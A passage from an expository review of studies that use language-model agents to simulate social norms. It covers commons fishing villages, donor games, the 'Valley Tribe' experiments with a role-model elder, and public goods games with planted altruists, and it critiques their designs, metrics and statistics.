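To find out what kept villages alive, they removed parts of the design and reran it on three models. Villages with neither information about peers nor a shared policy lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those with only information about peers lasted 17.6, and those with only voting lasted 27.1. Villages that voted without seeing their peers' results and started out selfish lasted 38.2 rounds, sometimes longer than with the full design. Watching successful neighbours added little by itself, probably because the most successful fisher in the short run is often the one who takes too much, just as the top earner in a public goods game is someone who held back contributions.

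An elder could influence a tribe through conduct that followers see or through principles that they receive as text in their prompts. If the results of the lake simulation carry over, the text could have a much larger effect than the conduct. Researchers cannot attribute the result to the elder's conduct if a simulation supplies both.

### How much depends on the backbone model

Gupta and colleagues compared seven models. On the rich lake, villages run by DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the 50-round limit, while those run by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o ended around round 30 whatever maxims they started with. With smaller models, selfish villages tended to last longer, because altruistic ones sometimes fished so little that someone starved. On the poor lake, villages run by the three larger models did better with altruistic maxims, while those run by the smaller models collapsed early with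 either kind of maxim.

On the rich lake, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival, and the mix of altruistic and selfish maxims accounted for 2%. On the poor lake, they accounted for 6% and 2%, and differences in how models responded to the same mix accounted for another 11%. These shares are imprecise because each condition had only ten runs, but the gap on the rich lake is wide. The villagers' final personal norms also resembled those in other villages run by the same developer's models more than they reflected the starting maxims.

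This looks like the opposite of the hunter-gatherer result, where three models gave much the same answer. The difference may depend on how strictly the prompts hold an agent to its assigned disposition. Zhou and colleagues give their agents a full description of a moral type and have the model check its answers against that description at every step, while Gupta and colleagues supply a single line and let the model rewrite it. The looser design lets the model's training influence the agents' behavior more, so its results are less informative about altruism and selfishness in general.

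DeepSeek-R1's villagers began with a policy of recommending full effort, but had cut the target to 0.6 by round 10. GPT-4o's villagers did not reach the same target until round 30. By round 40, DeepSeek-R1's villagers had also adopted, without anyone suggesting it, a welfare scheme in which everyone contributed part of their earnings to a common pool to keep poorer neighbours alive. They could not carry it out because the game has no action for transferring fish. Scoring the village only on its stated norms would therefore make it look very generous, even though its villagers had no way to share.

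*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) assigns its agents no moral dispositions. The agents play a donor game, in which one player gives up some resources and the other receives twice that amount. Donors can see how the recipient treated others in recent rounds. At the end of each generation, the richer half of the agents survive, and newcomers write strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies. The experimenters supply only the rules and the aim of accumulating resources, so any generosity has to come from the model, the interaction or the inherited strategies.

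In Vallinder and Hughes's experiments, groups run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had much higher average scores than groups run by Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups run by GPT-4o. When players could spend resources to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited. The rules were the same for all three models, so the environment alone cannot explain the ranking. The ranking applies to these 2024 models and may not hold for their successors.

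Runs with the same model also diverged, and Vallinder and Hughes suspect that small differences at the start can grow over the generations. A tribe with an elder could therefore, by chance, end up more generous than a tribe without one. Separating the elder's effect from chance takes many runs of each kind of tribe, on the same backbone model and with prompts that differ only in the elder.

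## How the Valley Tribe simulation of role models works

Liao and colleagues built the Valley Tribe on the software that Zhou and colleagues wrote for their hunter-gatherers, and reused its four moral types. Unlike the hunter-gatherers, members of the Valley Tribe can revise their stated values, which they do every evening. But nothing in the published design rewrites the paragraph describing an agent's moral type. A selfish follower can therefore reach day 30 with stated values that no longer match the selfish paragraph still in its prompt.

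### The tribe and its members

A standard run has seven followers, lasts 30 days and uses GPT-4o as the backbone model. Liao and colleagues ran each game three times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Each agent takes one action a day, so the three runs of a game yield at most 7 × 30 × 3 = 630 follower actions.

A follower starts with 24 health points and 6 units of food. The program treats 8 health points as critically low. Elder Yuri starts with 396 health points out of a maximum of 400, and has a physical ability of 8.5, compared with 5 for a follower. Despite the title, Yuri is 28, and the followers are 22. Followers can live to 60, so none would die of old age during a run even if they aged a year every day.

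A configuration file sets how many followers have each moral type. In their analysis, Liao and colleagues count universal, reciprocal and kin-focused followers as "prosocial" and the rest as "selfish". The prosocial group therefore includes agents whose prompt allows them to rob or kill anyone outside their family.

The agents choose from seven actions, which Liao and colleagues label as follows:

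| Action | What it does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Gather food | Collects food from the valley | Neutral |
| Rest | Restores health | Neutral |
| Do nothing | Skips the turn | Neutral |
| Share food | Gives a chosen amount to another agent | Prosocial |
| Form an alliance | Creates a cooperative bond with another agent | Prosocial |
| Exploit resources | Extracts resources destructively | Antisocial |
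| Rob | Takes a chosen amount from another agent by force | Antisocial |

Gathering improves health slightly but steadily, while exploiting improves it a lot quickly and harms the valley. The published settings don't include the size of these gains, so anyone rebuilding the simulation would need to take them from the public code. The list of actions doesn't include having children, although the selfish prompt makes reproduction one of the agent's two goals. The settings do include a health cost for reproduction, which may be left over from the hunter-gatherer simulation.

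### One day in the valley

Each day has five phases, and the program sends each agent a separate prompt in each phase. One follower, logged as reproductive_2, has the selfish drive and began by exploiting the valley's resources.

In the planning phase, the agent considers its health, food, allies, long-term goals and social surroundings, and writes a short-term plan. It can also add to a long-term memory field, which it fills in again in later phases. By day 8, the agent reproductive_2 intended to "build a reliable alliance with universal_1" and described this as following Yuri's successful model.

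In the action phase, the agent chooses one of the seven actions and explains why. All agents, including followers with the selfish drive, receive a prompt with the reminder that exploiting and robbing "may help in the short term but are morally questionable". The agent then reviews its first answer and can revise it. The program checks that the final choice is valid before carrying it out.

The program next compiles the day's main events into a public bulletin called the "Tribe Daily", which all agents read in the observation phase. The bulletin covers gifts of food, new alliances, warnings about exploitation, alerts about robberies and special announcements. Followers learn about Yuri's generosity mostly from this bulletin, unless they receive the food themselves. Robbers can't count on secrecy, because the bulletin may report what they did. The design includes no private choice that would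 show whether an agent has internalised a norm.

In the voting phase, each follower rates Yuri from 1 to 10 on how much it agrees or identifies with the elder's actions and philosophy, and gives a reason. Followers vote every day, so each one rates Yuri 30 times in a run. The listed contents of the bulletin don't include ratings, and it's unclear whether an agent ever learns how others rated it.

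At the end of the day, the agent reflects on why its actions had the results they did, draws a guiding principle from its conduct, and updates its numerical beliefs. It also writes a strategy for the next day and notes on any dilemma between cooperation and selfishness. In the preprint, Liao and colleagues print a reflection prompt addressed to a relief officer who distributes medical supplies after a disaster. This is probably a copying mistake, because the reflections they quote are about the valley. The conference version has a prompt that fits the simulation.

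From day 2 on, the program adds the agent's most recent log entries, up to six, to its prompts. Each entry contains that day's bulletin, the guiding principle from the agent's reflection and the agent's health at the end of the day. On day 20, for example, the agent receives its entries for days 14 to 19.

Liao and colleagues say that agents receive this memory and the current bulletin each day. They don't list the numerical beliefs among this information, so an agent may not see its own numbers when it chooses an action. If it doesn't, the numbers would only record what the agent concluded in the evening, and that conclusion could affect the next day's actions only through the guiding principle and the agent's other notes.

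### Beliefs and the SVO-style score

The numerical beliefs come from expectancy-value theory. An expectancy is an agent's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that a kind of action will turn out well. Values range from −1 to 1. Agents have expectancies for cooperation, sharing, exploitation and robbery, and values for the same four plus sustainability.

The SVO-style score uses four of the values:

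SVO = (V_ally + V_share) − (V_exploit + V_rob)

The settings give no separate value for alliances, but in the preprint's appendix Liao and colleagues write the same formula with the value for cooperation in place of V_ally. For a follower at the start of a run, the score is therefore

(0.40 + 0.30) − (0.70 + 0.70) = −0.70

The same calculation gives the starting scores of the role models:

| Agent | Cooperation | Sharing | Exploitation | Robbery | Score |
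|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Elder Yuri | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.90 | −1.00 | +3.60 |
| Warlord Korg | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −2.80 |
| Yuri after the collapse | −0.70 | −0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −3.25 |

Liao and colleagues call the follower's starting beliefs "neutral", but their score is on the selfish side of zero. They list only one set of starting values for followers. If they used it for every moral type, a universal agent, whose prompt forbids robbery in any situation, would start by valuing robbery as highly as a selfish agent does. The universal agent's score could then rise on the first evening because the model adjusts the numbers to match the prompt, regardless of what Yuri has done.

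An agent can also score above zero while still approving of robbery. If a follower lowers its values for exploitation and robbery from 0.70 to 0.34 each and changes nothing else, its score becomes +0.02, although it still regards both as desirable.

The score leaves out expectancies altogether, although two of the three functions of role models in the motivational theory work mainly through them. At the start, a follower's expectancy is 0.30 for cooperation and 0.50 for exploitation. Multiplying each by the matching value gives the follower's motivation:

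cooperation: 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

exploitation: 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35

If Yuri's example raises the follower's expectancy for cooperation to 0.90, its motivation to cooperate becomes 0.36, slightly more than its motivation to exploit. The follower now has a reason to change its behaviour, although in the simulation the language model chooses the action and need not follow this arithmetic. The follower's score is still −0.70, so the score can fail to reflect a role model's effect on what followers think will work, and actions need to be counted separately.

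Yuri's own starting beliefs show the difference between the two kinds of number. The elder expects exploitation to succeed more often than cooperation, with expectancies of 0.80 and 0.70, but considers exploitation wrong.

### The four games

In the Alignment game, Yuri, an elder with the universal moral type, is the only role model and stays cooperative for all 30 days. Each follower has its own moral type and the goal "Survive in the valley and interact with others." The game has no special events. According to the preprint, Liao and colleagues also set up the followers to regard Yuri as an important point of reference, so Yuri's standing is partly built in from the start.

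The Collapse game begins in the same way. On day 15, the program replaces Yuri's goal with one that begins "Cooperation is for fools" and changes his beliefs, which lowers the score from +3.60 to −3.25. The tribe also receives an announcement, headed "SHOCKING NEWS", that Yuri now considers cooperation foolish and will look out only for himself. Followers therefore hear about the change even if Yuri has not yet robbed anyone, so the game cannot separate the effect of his new conduct from that of the announcement. Yuri's failure is purely moral, since the change doesn't reduce his health or strength.

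The six-entry memory limits how long followers have a record of the old Yuri. From day 21, all six entries date from the collapse or later. What followers learned before the collapse can still affect them through their revised beliefs and anything they wrote in long-term memory.

The Conflict game adds a second role model, Warlord Korg, whose goal is "to be the strongest in the tribe". Korg starts with 380 health points and a physical ability of 9, so the two role models are similarly successful at the start. Followers are not assigned a side. They read about both role models and rate both every day. Korg is also powerful and may rob followers, so they could become less cooperative because of how Korg treats them as well as because of the example Korg sets.

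The Construction game has no elder or warlord. The program picks one follower at random and gives the others a prophecy that this agent "has special potential and will lead us to prosperity". They then rate the chosen follower every day. The design draws on the Pygmalion effect, in which people come to behave as others expect them to. In the preprint, Liao and colleagues write that the chosen follower gets "no special abilities or instructions", but their settings include a note in the follower's memory that people seem to look up to it, followed by "I feel a strange responsibility." If this follower becomes more generous, the note may be the cause, rather than the way the others treat it.

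Liao and colleagues also ran the tribe without a role model for comparison, but they don't specify whom the followers rated in those runs. As further checks, they tried two other backbone models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and larger tribes of 12 and 17 followers. They also tested two rewordings of the system prompt, but only in the Construction game, where Yuri is absent.

### The three ablations

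An ablation is a rerun with one component removed or disabled to see what that component contributed. Liao and colleagues based their ablations on the three functions of role models in the motivational theory and compared each ablation with the Alignment game.

To test whether followers copy Yuri because cooperation works, Liao and colleagues made the elder's cooperation fail. Yuri still tries to share food and form alliances, but the alliances fall through and the elder's reputation doesn't improve. This is closer to a material failure than the collapse is, because Yuri's character stays the same while the results get worse. However, they don't mention lowering Yuri's starting health. If it was still 396, Yuri kept failing at cooperation but was far healthier than the followers.

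Another ablation presents Yuri's success as unattainable. The elder does as well as before, but the followers are told that Yuri is a "Chosen One" with unique abilities that nobody can learn, and that they cannot repeat Yuri's success. (This label is unrelated to the chosen follower in the Construction game.) Followers can still share food and form alliances, and Liao and colleagues report no change in how well these actions work. The ablation therefore tests how agents respond to being told that they can't succeed, whereas the pupils in the Seoul experiment had to judge for themselves whether they could follow an exemplar.

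The last ablation removes the reflection phase at the end of the day, to test whether agents need to reflect on the role model before they adopt the elder's values. But agents normally update their values in that phase, and the score is calculated from those values, so without another way to update them, a follower's score would stay at −0.70 for the whole run. Liao and colleagues report scores that change, so some form of updating must have remained. They may have removed only the reflection on Yuri, since the removed step is called "reflect_on_model".

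The preprint's appendix describes a different test of inspiration, which the conference version omits. Liao and colleagues replaced Yuri with Strategist_Khan, who behaves the same way and is equally successful but gives only cold, utilitarian reasons for cooperating. This tests the theory more directly because it changes how admirable the role model is without affecting the followers' ability to revise their beliefs.

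## What the Valley Tribe experiments found

In the Alignment game, where Elder Yuri stays cooperative all month, selfish and prosocial followers ended with almost the same stated values. Liao and colleagues averaged each group's SVO-style scores over days 1 to 5 and days 26 to 30. The selfish followers' average rose from −0.16 to 0.88 and the prosocial followers' from 0.26 to 0.90, so the gap shrank from 0.42 to 0.02. The prosocial average was above zero from day 1 and the selfish average from day 4.

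Followers' behaviour changed as well. They formed almost no alliances at first but later formed them at a steady rate, and food sharing usually began after day 5. Exploitation and robbery together fell by about 65% between the start and end of the month. When selfish followers explained their actions, they often used words like "gain" and "maximize" early on, and words like "alliance" and "stability" later.

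Scores near 0.9 are still a long way from Yuri's 3.60. If every follower began at −0.70, as the published settings indicate, a rise to 0.90 closes

(0.90 + 0.70) / (3.60 + 0.70) = 1.60 / 4.30 ≈ 37%

of the distance. Measured from the averages for the first five days, prosocial followers closed 19% of it and selfish followers 28%. The two groups of followers converged on each other much more than on their role model.

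In Liao and colleagues' table, the standard deviation within the group of prosocial followers rose from 0.14 to 0.36 over time, while among selfish followers it hardly changed. Yet they also write that the variation narrowed, which they take as a sign of growing consistency.

### Stated values and behaviour

The appendix shows that the two groups still behaved very differently in the same game. Selfish followers shared almost no food, formed fewer alliances than prosocial followers, and exploited the valley much more. Prosocial followers hardly exploited it on any day, so most of the 65% fall in antisocial acts probably came from selfish followers. When Yuri was present, and perhaps because of Yuri, selfish followers did less harm and made more allies, but they shared almost nothing.

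The formula for the score makes this combination possible, because it counts alliances as heavily as sharing. Suppose a selfish follower ends the month with a value of 0.80 for alliances, 0.40 for sharing, 0.20 for exploitation and 0.10 for robbery. Its score is

(0.80 + 0.40) − (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.90

which equals the late prosocial average, although the follower still mildly approves of exploitation. An alliance costs a day's action but no food, and it may bring protection or gifts. An agent that cares only about its own survival has good reason to value one.

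A gap between an agent's words and actions is unsurprising while the selfish paragraph is still in its prompt. Language models often show such a gap even outside a simulated tribe. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports substantial differences between stated values and actions in all six models tested.

Liao and colleagues interpret the lack of sharing as resistance to internalising the norm, yet at the start of the same appendix section they write that the role model "ultimately converts even initially selfish individuals". The scores support that claim, but the food records support resistance. Sharing deserves more weight than a score the agent writes down in the evening, because it is the only prosocial action in the game that requires an agent to give up something it already has.

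### After Yuri's collapse

By day 15 of the Collapse game, prosocial and selfish followers both had positive average scores, with the prosocial followers ahead. Both averages dropped sharply when Yuri turned selfish. The prosocial average stayed above zero and soon began to recover, while the selfish average fell below zero and stayed there for most of the remaining two weeks.

Actions split in the same way. Selfish followers exploited and robbed more after the collapse and almost stopped acting prosocially. Prosocial followers shared a little less often than before but still avoided exploitation. Liao and colleagues describe a continuous decline among selfish followers in the main text, but in the appendix they describe a slow recovery that had almost reached zero by the end. The two descriptions suggest different conclusions about whether the damage was lasting or wearing off.

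The researchers attribute the resilience of prosocial followers to "moral inertia", meaning that a prosocial nature reduces the impact. The prompts could explain it more simply. A universal follower's prompt forbids robbery in any situation, while a selfish follower's prompt permits it. Once Yuri no longer gave selfish followers a reason to cooperate, each group may just have gone back to following its instructions.

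If so, two weeks of a good example had produced something closer to compliance than to internalisation in selfish followers. But Yuri, the elder, announced that cooperation was foolish and then set a bad example, rather than just ceasing to set a good one. Removing him quietly on day 15 would show whether the cooperation could last without him.

### Two rival role models

When Warlord Korg competes with Yuri for influence in the Conflict game, both groups of followers score consistently lower than in the Alignment game. Liao and colleagues describe this result as "norm loss". They calculate the difference for each day by subtracting the Conflict score from the Alignment score, and call it the "SVO deficit".

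The appendix also reports that the cumulative deficit grew steadily, and presents this as evidence that competition erodes cooperation over time. But a running total of positive numbers always grows, so only the daily figures can show erosion. If the daily deficit were a constant 0.3, the total would still rise from 3 after ten days to 9 after thirty.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the tribe split. In the main text, Liao and colleagues say the loss was widespread and the rivalry did not split the community into opposing moral camps. In an appendix on social identity theory, they say followers "polarized into stable moral factions, with divergence increasing over time". A third passage describes a gap between the scores of prosocial and selfish followers that never fully closed.

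That gap is not evidence of the kind of factions the theory requires. Prosocial and selfish followers had different prompts from the beginning, so they could differ all month without anyone joining Yuri's side or Korg's. The daily ratings would be more informative, because every follower rated both role models. If the followers were splitting into camps, one group would rate Yuri high and Korg low, another would do the opposite, and the difference would grow over the month. The paper does not include this analysis.

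### The chosen follower

In the Construction game, a prophecy was enough to give an ordinary follower a good initial reputation. The average rating of one chosen agent, reciprocal_3, rose from about 7 out of 10 on the first day to more than 9.5 by the end. A chosen universal agent also gained a high and stable rating. Chosen selfish agents had less consistent reputations, so a prophecy may give an agent a good start, but whether the reputation lasts may depend on the agent's type.

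The rise is hard to attribute to the prophecy alone, because the followers rated only the chosen agent. A reciprocal agent who makes alliances for a month might earn high ratings without any prophecy. To test this, followers could also rate a second reciprocal agent about whom they had heard nothing special.

Stated values in the rest of the tribe changed too. One selfish follower, reproductive_1, rose from −0.6 to +3.2, almost as high as Yuri's starting score. According to the preprint, reproductive_2 reached only 1.55 in the main simulation with Yuri present. Single agents can be unusual, however, and the group results in this game are less dramatic. Liao and colleagues describe a "striking convergence" in one paragraph of the appendix but say in another that the moral distance between the groups remained. Forming alliances was the most common action on nearly every day, but selfish followers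 continued to exploit and occasionally rob others.

### What the ablations changed

The table gives the results of the three ablations in the conference version, with the Alignment game for comparison. The fifth column shows the rise from the listed starting score of −0.70.

| Condition | Followers | Days 1–5 | Days 26–30 | Rise from −0.70 | Reported change | First day above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
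| Alignment game | Prosocial | 0.26 | 0.90 | 1.60 | +0.64 | 1 |
| Alignment game | Selfish | −0.16 | 0.88 | 1.58 | +1.04 | 4 |
| Cooperation fails | Prosocial | −0.62 | 0.73 | 1.43 | +1.35 | 10 |
| Cooperation fails | Selfish | −0.65 | −0.60 | 0.10 | +0.05 | Never |
| Success unattainable | Prosocial | −0.59 | 0.63 | 1.33 | +1.22 | 10 |
| Success unattainable | Selfish | −0.71 | −0.21 | 0.49 | +0.50 | Never |
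| No reflection on Yuri | Prosocial | −0.62 | 0.68 | 1.38 | +1.30 | 19 |
| No reflection on Yuri | Selfish | −0.61 | −0.06 | 0.64 | +0.55 | 29 |

By the reported changes, prosocial followers gained about twice as much in the ablations, where something was wrong with Yuri, as in the Alignment game, where nothing was. The difference comes from when the measurement starts. Followers in the Alignment game had already moved a long way within the first five days, and the reported change leaves out most of that movement, while followers in the ablations had hardly moved by then.

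It's unclear why the ablations started so slowly. Yuri's failures might discourage selfish followers from the first day. But it would be odd for a universal follower to keep valuing robbery, against its own prompt, because it heard that Yuri has unique gifts. The ablations may have differed from the Alignment game in some other setting. Comparing late scores is safer, though such a difference could affect them too.

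Prosocial followers finished between 0.63 and 0.73 in the ablations, not far below their 0.90 in the Alignment game. Whether Yuri succeeded made little difference to them, so their assigned type, or the backbone model's own tendencies, may account for most of their rise. The damage to Yuri's example affected selfish followers far more. They finished at −0.60, −0.21 and −0.06, compared with 0.88 in the Alignment game.

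Liao and colleagues also ran tribes without a role model, and the results complicate this explanation. They report that selfish followers barely improved, while prosocial followers gained "only marginally". If the assigned type were enough on its own, prosocial followers should have risen there as well. Perhaps they respond to an elder who tries to do good even when the attempts fail, which would still be an influence of the role model. But the comparison covers all four games, including one with no elder, so it may not match the ablations closely enough to show whether this is right.

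Yuri's followers might also have been moving towards a score that GPT-4o tends to produce. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) tests for this by starting otherwise identical groups from different opinions. If the end point depends on the start, the agents are averaging each other's views, but if every group ends in the same place, the answer comes from the model. In Yang's tests, groups averaged their opinions on debatable questions such as remote work, but some models pulled the group towards their own answer on settled facts. The published settings for the Valley Tribe give followers only one set of starting values. Starting a few tribes at +2 would show whether followers only rise to 0.9 or also drift down to it from above.

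### Imitation of success or group identity

According to the abstract, "identity-driven conformity" substantially reshaped the agents' initial dispositions. This claim applies mainly to the selfish followers, who had the most to change. The most direct evidence about them is the ablation in which Yuri's cooperation fails. In that ablation, Yuri's character and intentions stayed the same, but the selfish followers' average moved by only 0.05. Liao and colleagues themselves conclude from this result that followers copy the perceived success of prosocial behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

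The agents' stated reasons also support this. On day 17, reproductive_2 said it strongly agreed with Yuri's philosophy because the philosophy "promotes sustained tribal stability". Liao and colleagues present this agreement in the preprint as genuine alignment. The agent is praising the philosophy for its result, although a reason written by a language model is weak evidence of what caused its choice.

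An identity theorist could reply that Yuri also loses standing when he fails, so he may no longer represent the tribe. Followers who tried to ally with him might also have learned from their own disappointment rather than from watching his. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping Yuri successful but having him come from a rival valley. Identity theory predicts that followers would then copy him less, as students did when a successful cheat wore a rival university's shirt. None of the four games varies group membership, even though the Alignment game is labelled "Social Identity" in the preprint's settings.

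The best evidence that admiration matters comes from the preprint's ablation with the coldly utilitarian Strategist_Khan. Liao and colleagues report that followers learned to form alliances but hardly raised the value they placed on cooperation. One reflection reads, "Khan's strategy works, but I don't respect his methods." This suggests that success can spread behaviour without spreading values. However, they give no scores for this ablation. Khan's speeches also describe cooperation in purely practical terms, which the model could repeat in its reflections even if followers admired him.

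Experiments with other agents do not clearly favour either explanation. Yang measured how far an agent's opinion moves when a neighbour's opinion changes by one point. A DeepSeek model's opinion moved 0.47 points, and it moved 0.50 points in response to a bare number with no neighbour attached. For a Claude model, the figures were 0.11 and 0.09. An agent can therefore move towards someone's position without any sense of belonging to the same group.

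Language-model agents don't automatically imitate success either. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 16 agents searched a grid for the highest payoff. Each agent could see where three neighbours had searched and what they had earned. The agents' copying depended largely on where their neighbours had searched rather than on what those neighbours had earned. The experiment had no moral content and used a different model, so it doesn't overturn the Valley Tribe result. But it is a reason not to assume that language-model agents generally follow whoever is doing best.

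For selfish followers run by GPT-4o, imitation of success explains the published results better than identity does. The same ablation also counts against the idea that the model's trained helpfulness was the only cause. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) found that, across a set of models that included GPT-4o, more than half of the simulated people failed to express their assigned values from the outset. Selfish followers in the Valley Tribe might likewise have abandoned their drive without Yuri's influence. But when his cooperation failed, their scores stayed selfish all month, so something about a successful Yuri probably mattered.

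### Reruns with other models, larger groups and new wording

Liao and colleagues also repeated the simulation with two other backbone models. Scores rose in both groups with all three models, but the groups converged only with GPT-4o.

| Backbone model | Prosocial, early to late | Selfish, early to late | Gap, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 to 0.90 | −0.16 to 0.88 | 0.42 to 0.02 |
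| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.20 to 1.43 | −0.70 to 0.36 | 0.90 to 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.18 to 0.82 | −0.52 to 0.24 | 0.70 to 0.58 |

With MiniMax, the gap grew. Selfish followers also took longer to reach a positive average with MiniMax (day 13) and Gemini (day 11) than with GPT-4o, and then lost more of what they had gained. By the last five days, their score was 62% of its peak with MiniMax and 53% with Gemini, compared with 87% with GPT-4o. The reruns support the claim that stated values become more prosocial in these tribes, but not the claim that followers with different drives come to share the same values, which is closer to what collective morality means. The published ablations were not repeated with MiniMax or Gemini, so the evidence for imitation of success comes from GPT-4o alone.

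Larger groups gave almost exactly the same results as the standard seven followers. With 12 followers, the selfish average rose from −0.20 to 0.87, and with 17 it rose from −0.23 to 0.86. Prosocial followers gained 0.64 at all three sizes and also with Gemini. Such close agreement is surprising given the reported spread of 0.25 to 0.40 around the late averages, so an independent rerun with the public code would be a useful check.

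The rewordings had more effect than Liao and colleagues suggest when they call the variation negligible. Selfish followers gained more than prosocial followers with one wording (0.66 against 0.33) but less with the other (0.47 against 0.57). Late scores were more similar across the two wordings, at 0.67 and 0.75 for prosocial followers and 0.46 and 0.40 for selfish ones.

Those runs used the Construction game, so they don't show how wording affects Yuri's influence. They are still a useful comparison because the tribe had no elder. If selfish followers started at −0.70, they rose by 1.10 to 1.16, about 70% of their rise under Yuri. A prophecy about an ordinary follower may therefore have much of the effect of a powerful and consistently generous elder. In the lake simulation by Gupta and colleagues, shared text also affected the villagers more than information about successful neighbours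 did.

### Differences between the two versions

The March 2026 preprint and the July conference version contain the same three sets of ablation results but list them under different ablations. The preprint's table also doesn't match its text. The figures below are the reported changes for selfish followers.

| Ablation | Conference version | Preprint, text | Preprint, table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation fails | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
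| Success unattainable | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| No reflection on Yuri | +0.55 | +0.50 | +0.55 |

The swap between the unattainable and no-reflection ablations barely affects the argument because their results are so similar. If the preprint's table were right, it would matter much more, because selfish followers would have improved somewhat under a failing Yuri and not changed when told that his success was out of reach. That would make attainability the decisive factor. The table is probably mislabelled, since the conference version and the preprint's text both give +0.05 for the failing Yuri. The original logs could confirm this.

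Other discrepancies are smaller. The preprint lists five moral types in one table, including "non_moral", but includes prompts for only four. It mentions three rewordings of the system prompt, while the conference version mentions two, and it still contains part of a reply to reviewers. The appendix of both versions plots scores for nine followers with different names, but a standard run has only seven, so the mix of moral types may have changed from run to run.

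### What three runs can establish

The seven followers in a tribe read about each other every day, so only whole runs count as independent tests. Liao and colleagues made three runs of each experiment, which is enough to detect a very large effect. Selfish followers ended at 0.88 in the Alignment game and at −0.60 when cooperation failed, a difference of 1.48, with reported spreads of 0.23 and 0.15. If those spreads describe variation between runs, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

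Three runs are too few to establish the smaller differences. Prosocial followers ended at 0.90 (spread 0.40) in the Alignment game and at 0.68 (spread 0.54) without reflection, so it is unclear whether reflection affected them. It is also unclear whether attainability or reflection matters more for selfish followers, whose late scores were −0.21 (spread 0.35) and −0.06 (spread 0.24).

With three runs per condition, a test that uses only the ranking of the runs can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The six ranks can be divided between the two conditions in 20 ways, and in two of these every run from one condition ranks above every run from the other. If the conditions don't differ, a perfect separation therefore has a probability of 2 in 20, or 0.10. With five runs per condition, the probability is 2 in 252, or about 0.008. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026)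 reports this value for several measures, but none of them met the threshold after a correction for 15 comparisons.

Researchers can learn more from three seeds by running them in many settings. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) uses three seeds for each of 36 combinations of model, topic and network, and counts how often an effect has the same sign in all three. When there is no real effect, the signs match by chance about one time in four, so a match in most combinations is much stronger evidence than a match in one. Researchers can also run more simulations. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes 30 independent runs of a simulated online forum, each covering 30 days, the length of a month in the valley.

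Liao and colleagues name three limitations: prompt design still influences the agents' reasoning, the valley leaves out much of the complexity of real societies, and the predefined roles and simplified motives may limit how far the findings generalise. They don't list the number of runs as a limitation, or the difference between what selfish followers said they valued and what they did with their food.

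## Planted altruists in a public goods game

Elder Yuri never leaves the Valley Tribe during a run, so his followers always have a role model in view. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler experiment in which the role models are later removed. Language-model agents played a public goods game alongside scripted players, called anchoring agents, that gave away everything they had in every round. The language-model agents then played a game with strangers. Continued generosity there would suggest that an agent had internalised the example rather than only complied with it. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had mostly complied.

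### The game

Ten players start with 10 tokens each and play ten rounds. In every round, each player chooses what share of its current wealth to put into a common pot. The program triples the pot and divides it equally, and players carry their wealth into the next round. For a player with wealth W who gives the share c,

wealth after the round = W × (1 − c) + (3/10) × (all tokens in the pot)

A player therefore gets back 0.3 tokens for each token it gives. The table shows a first round in which every ordinary player gives half.

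| | No anchoring agent | One anchoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the pot | 50 | 55 |
| Pot after tripling | 150 | 165 |
| Each player's share | 15 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary player ends with | 20 | 21.5 |
| Anchoring agent ends with | – | 16.5 |

The anchoring agent ends with 3.5 fewer tokens than if it had given half like the others, and each of the others ends with 1.5 more.

Hu and colleagues varied the backbone model (GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3), the number of anchoring agents (none, one or two), what players saw of each other's contributions, and whether they knew when the game would end. Players saw what each individual gave in public games, but only the group's average in anonymous games. Some groups knew there would be ten rounds, while others were told that the game would go on indefinitely. The researchers ran three sessions of each of the 36 combinations, for a total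 of 108 sessions and 972 language-model agents. In every round, an agent wrote out its reasoning, predicted the average share the others would give, and chose its own share. Every three rounds it also summarised its recent reasoning, and the program added the summary to later prompts.

Carrying wealth forward changes the incentives more than Hu and colleagues acknowledge. As they point out, a player earns most by giving nothing while others cooperate, but this is true of a single round and not always of the whole game. Suppose a player gives one extra token in round 8 and the others always give half their wealth. The player loses 0.7 tokens at first, and the other nine gain 2.7 between them. In round 9 they put half of that gain into the pot, which returns 0.405 tokens to the player. In round 10 they put in half of what the gain has grown to, which returns another 0.749. The player therefore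 gets back about 1.15 tokens for the 0.7 lost. A purely selfish player who expected the others to keep giving half should give in each of the first eight rounds and stop for the last two. An anchoring agent makes early giving even more profitable, because it returns all the tokens it receives to the pot.

### How giving changed over ten rounds

Without anchoring agents, players typically gave a share of around 55% at first, and this fell by 3.1 percentage points a round. One anchoring agent added 2.9 points a round, which offset almost all of the decline, and two added 4.3, which reversed it. A group that starts at 55% and follows these trends would give about 27% in the last round with no anchoring agent, 53% with one and 66% with two. Making contributions public had about as much effect as one anchoring agent.

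These slopes are for DeepSeek-V3, Hu and colleagues' reference model. GPT-4.1's contributions started higher and fell faster, by about 4.5 points a round. Gemini's rose by about 1.3 points a round even with no altruist in the group, so there was no decline for an altruist to prevent. Other studies have found similar variety. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) sorts models in a related game by whether their cooperation rises, falls, hardly changes or swings back and forth. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that eight of eleven models gave about as much as people do at the start of a public goods game, but none did at the end.

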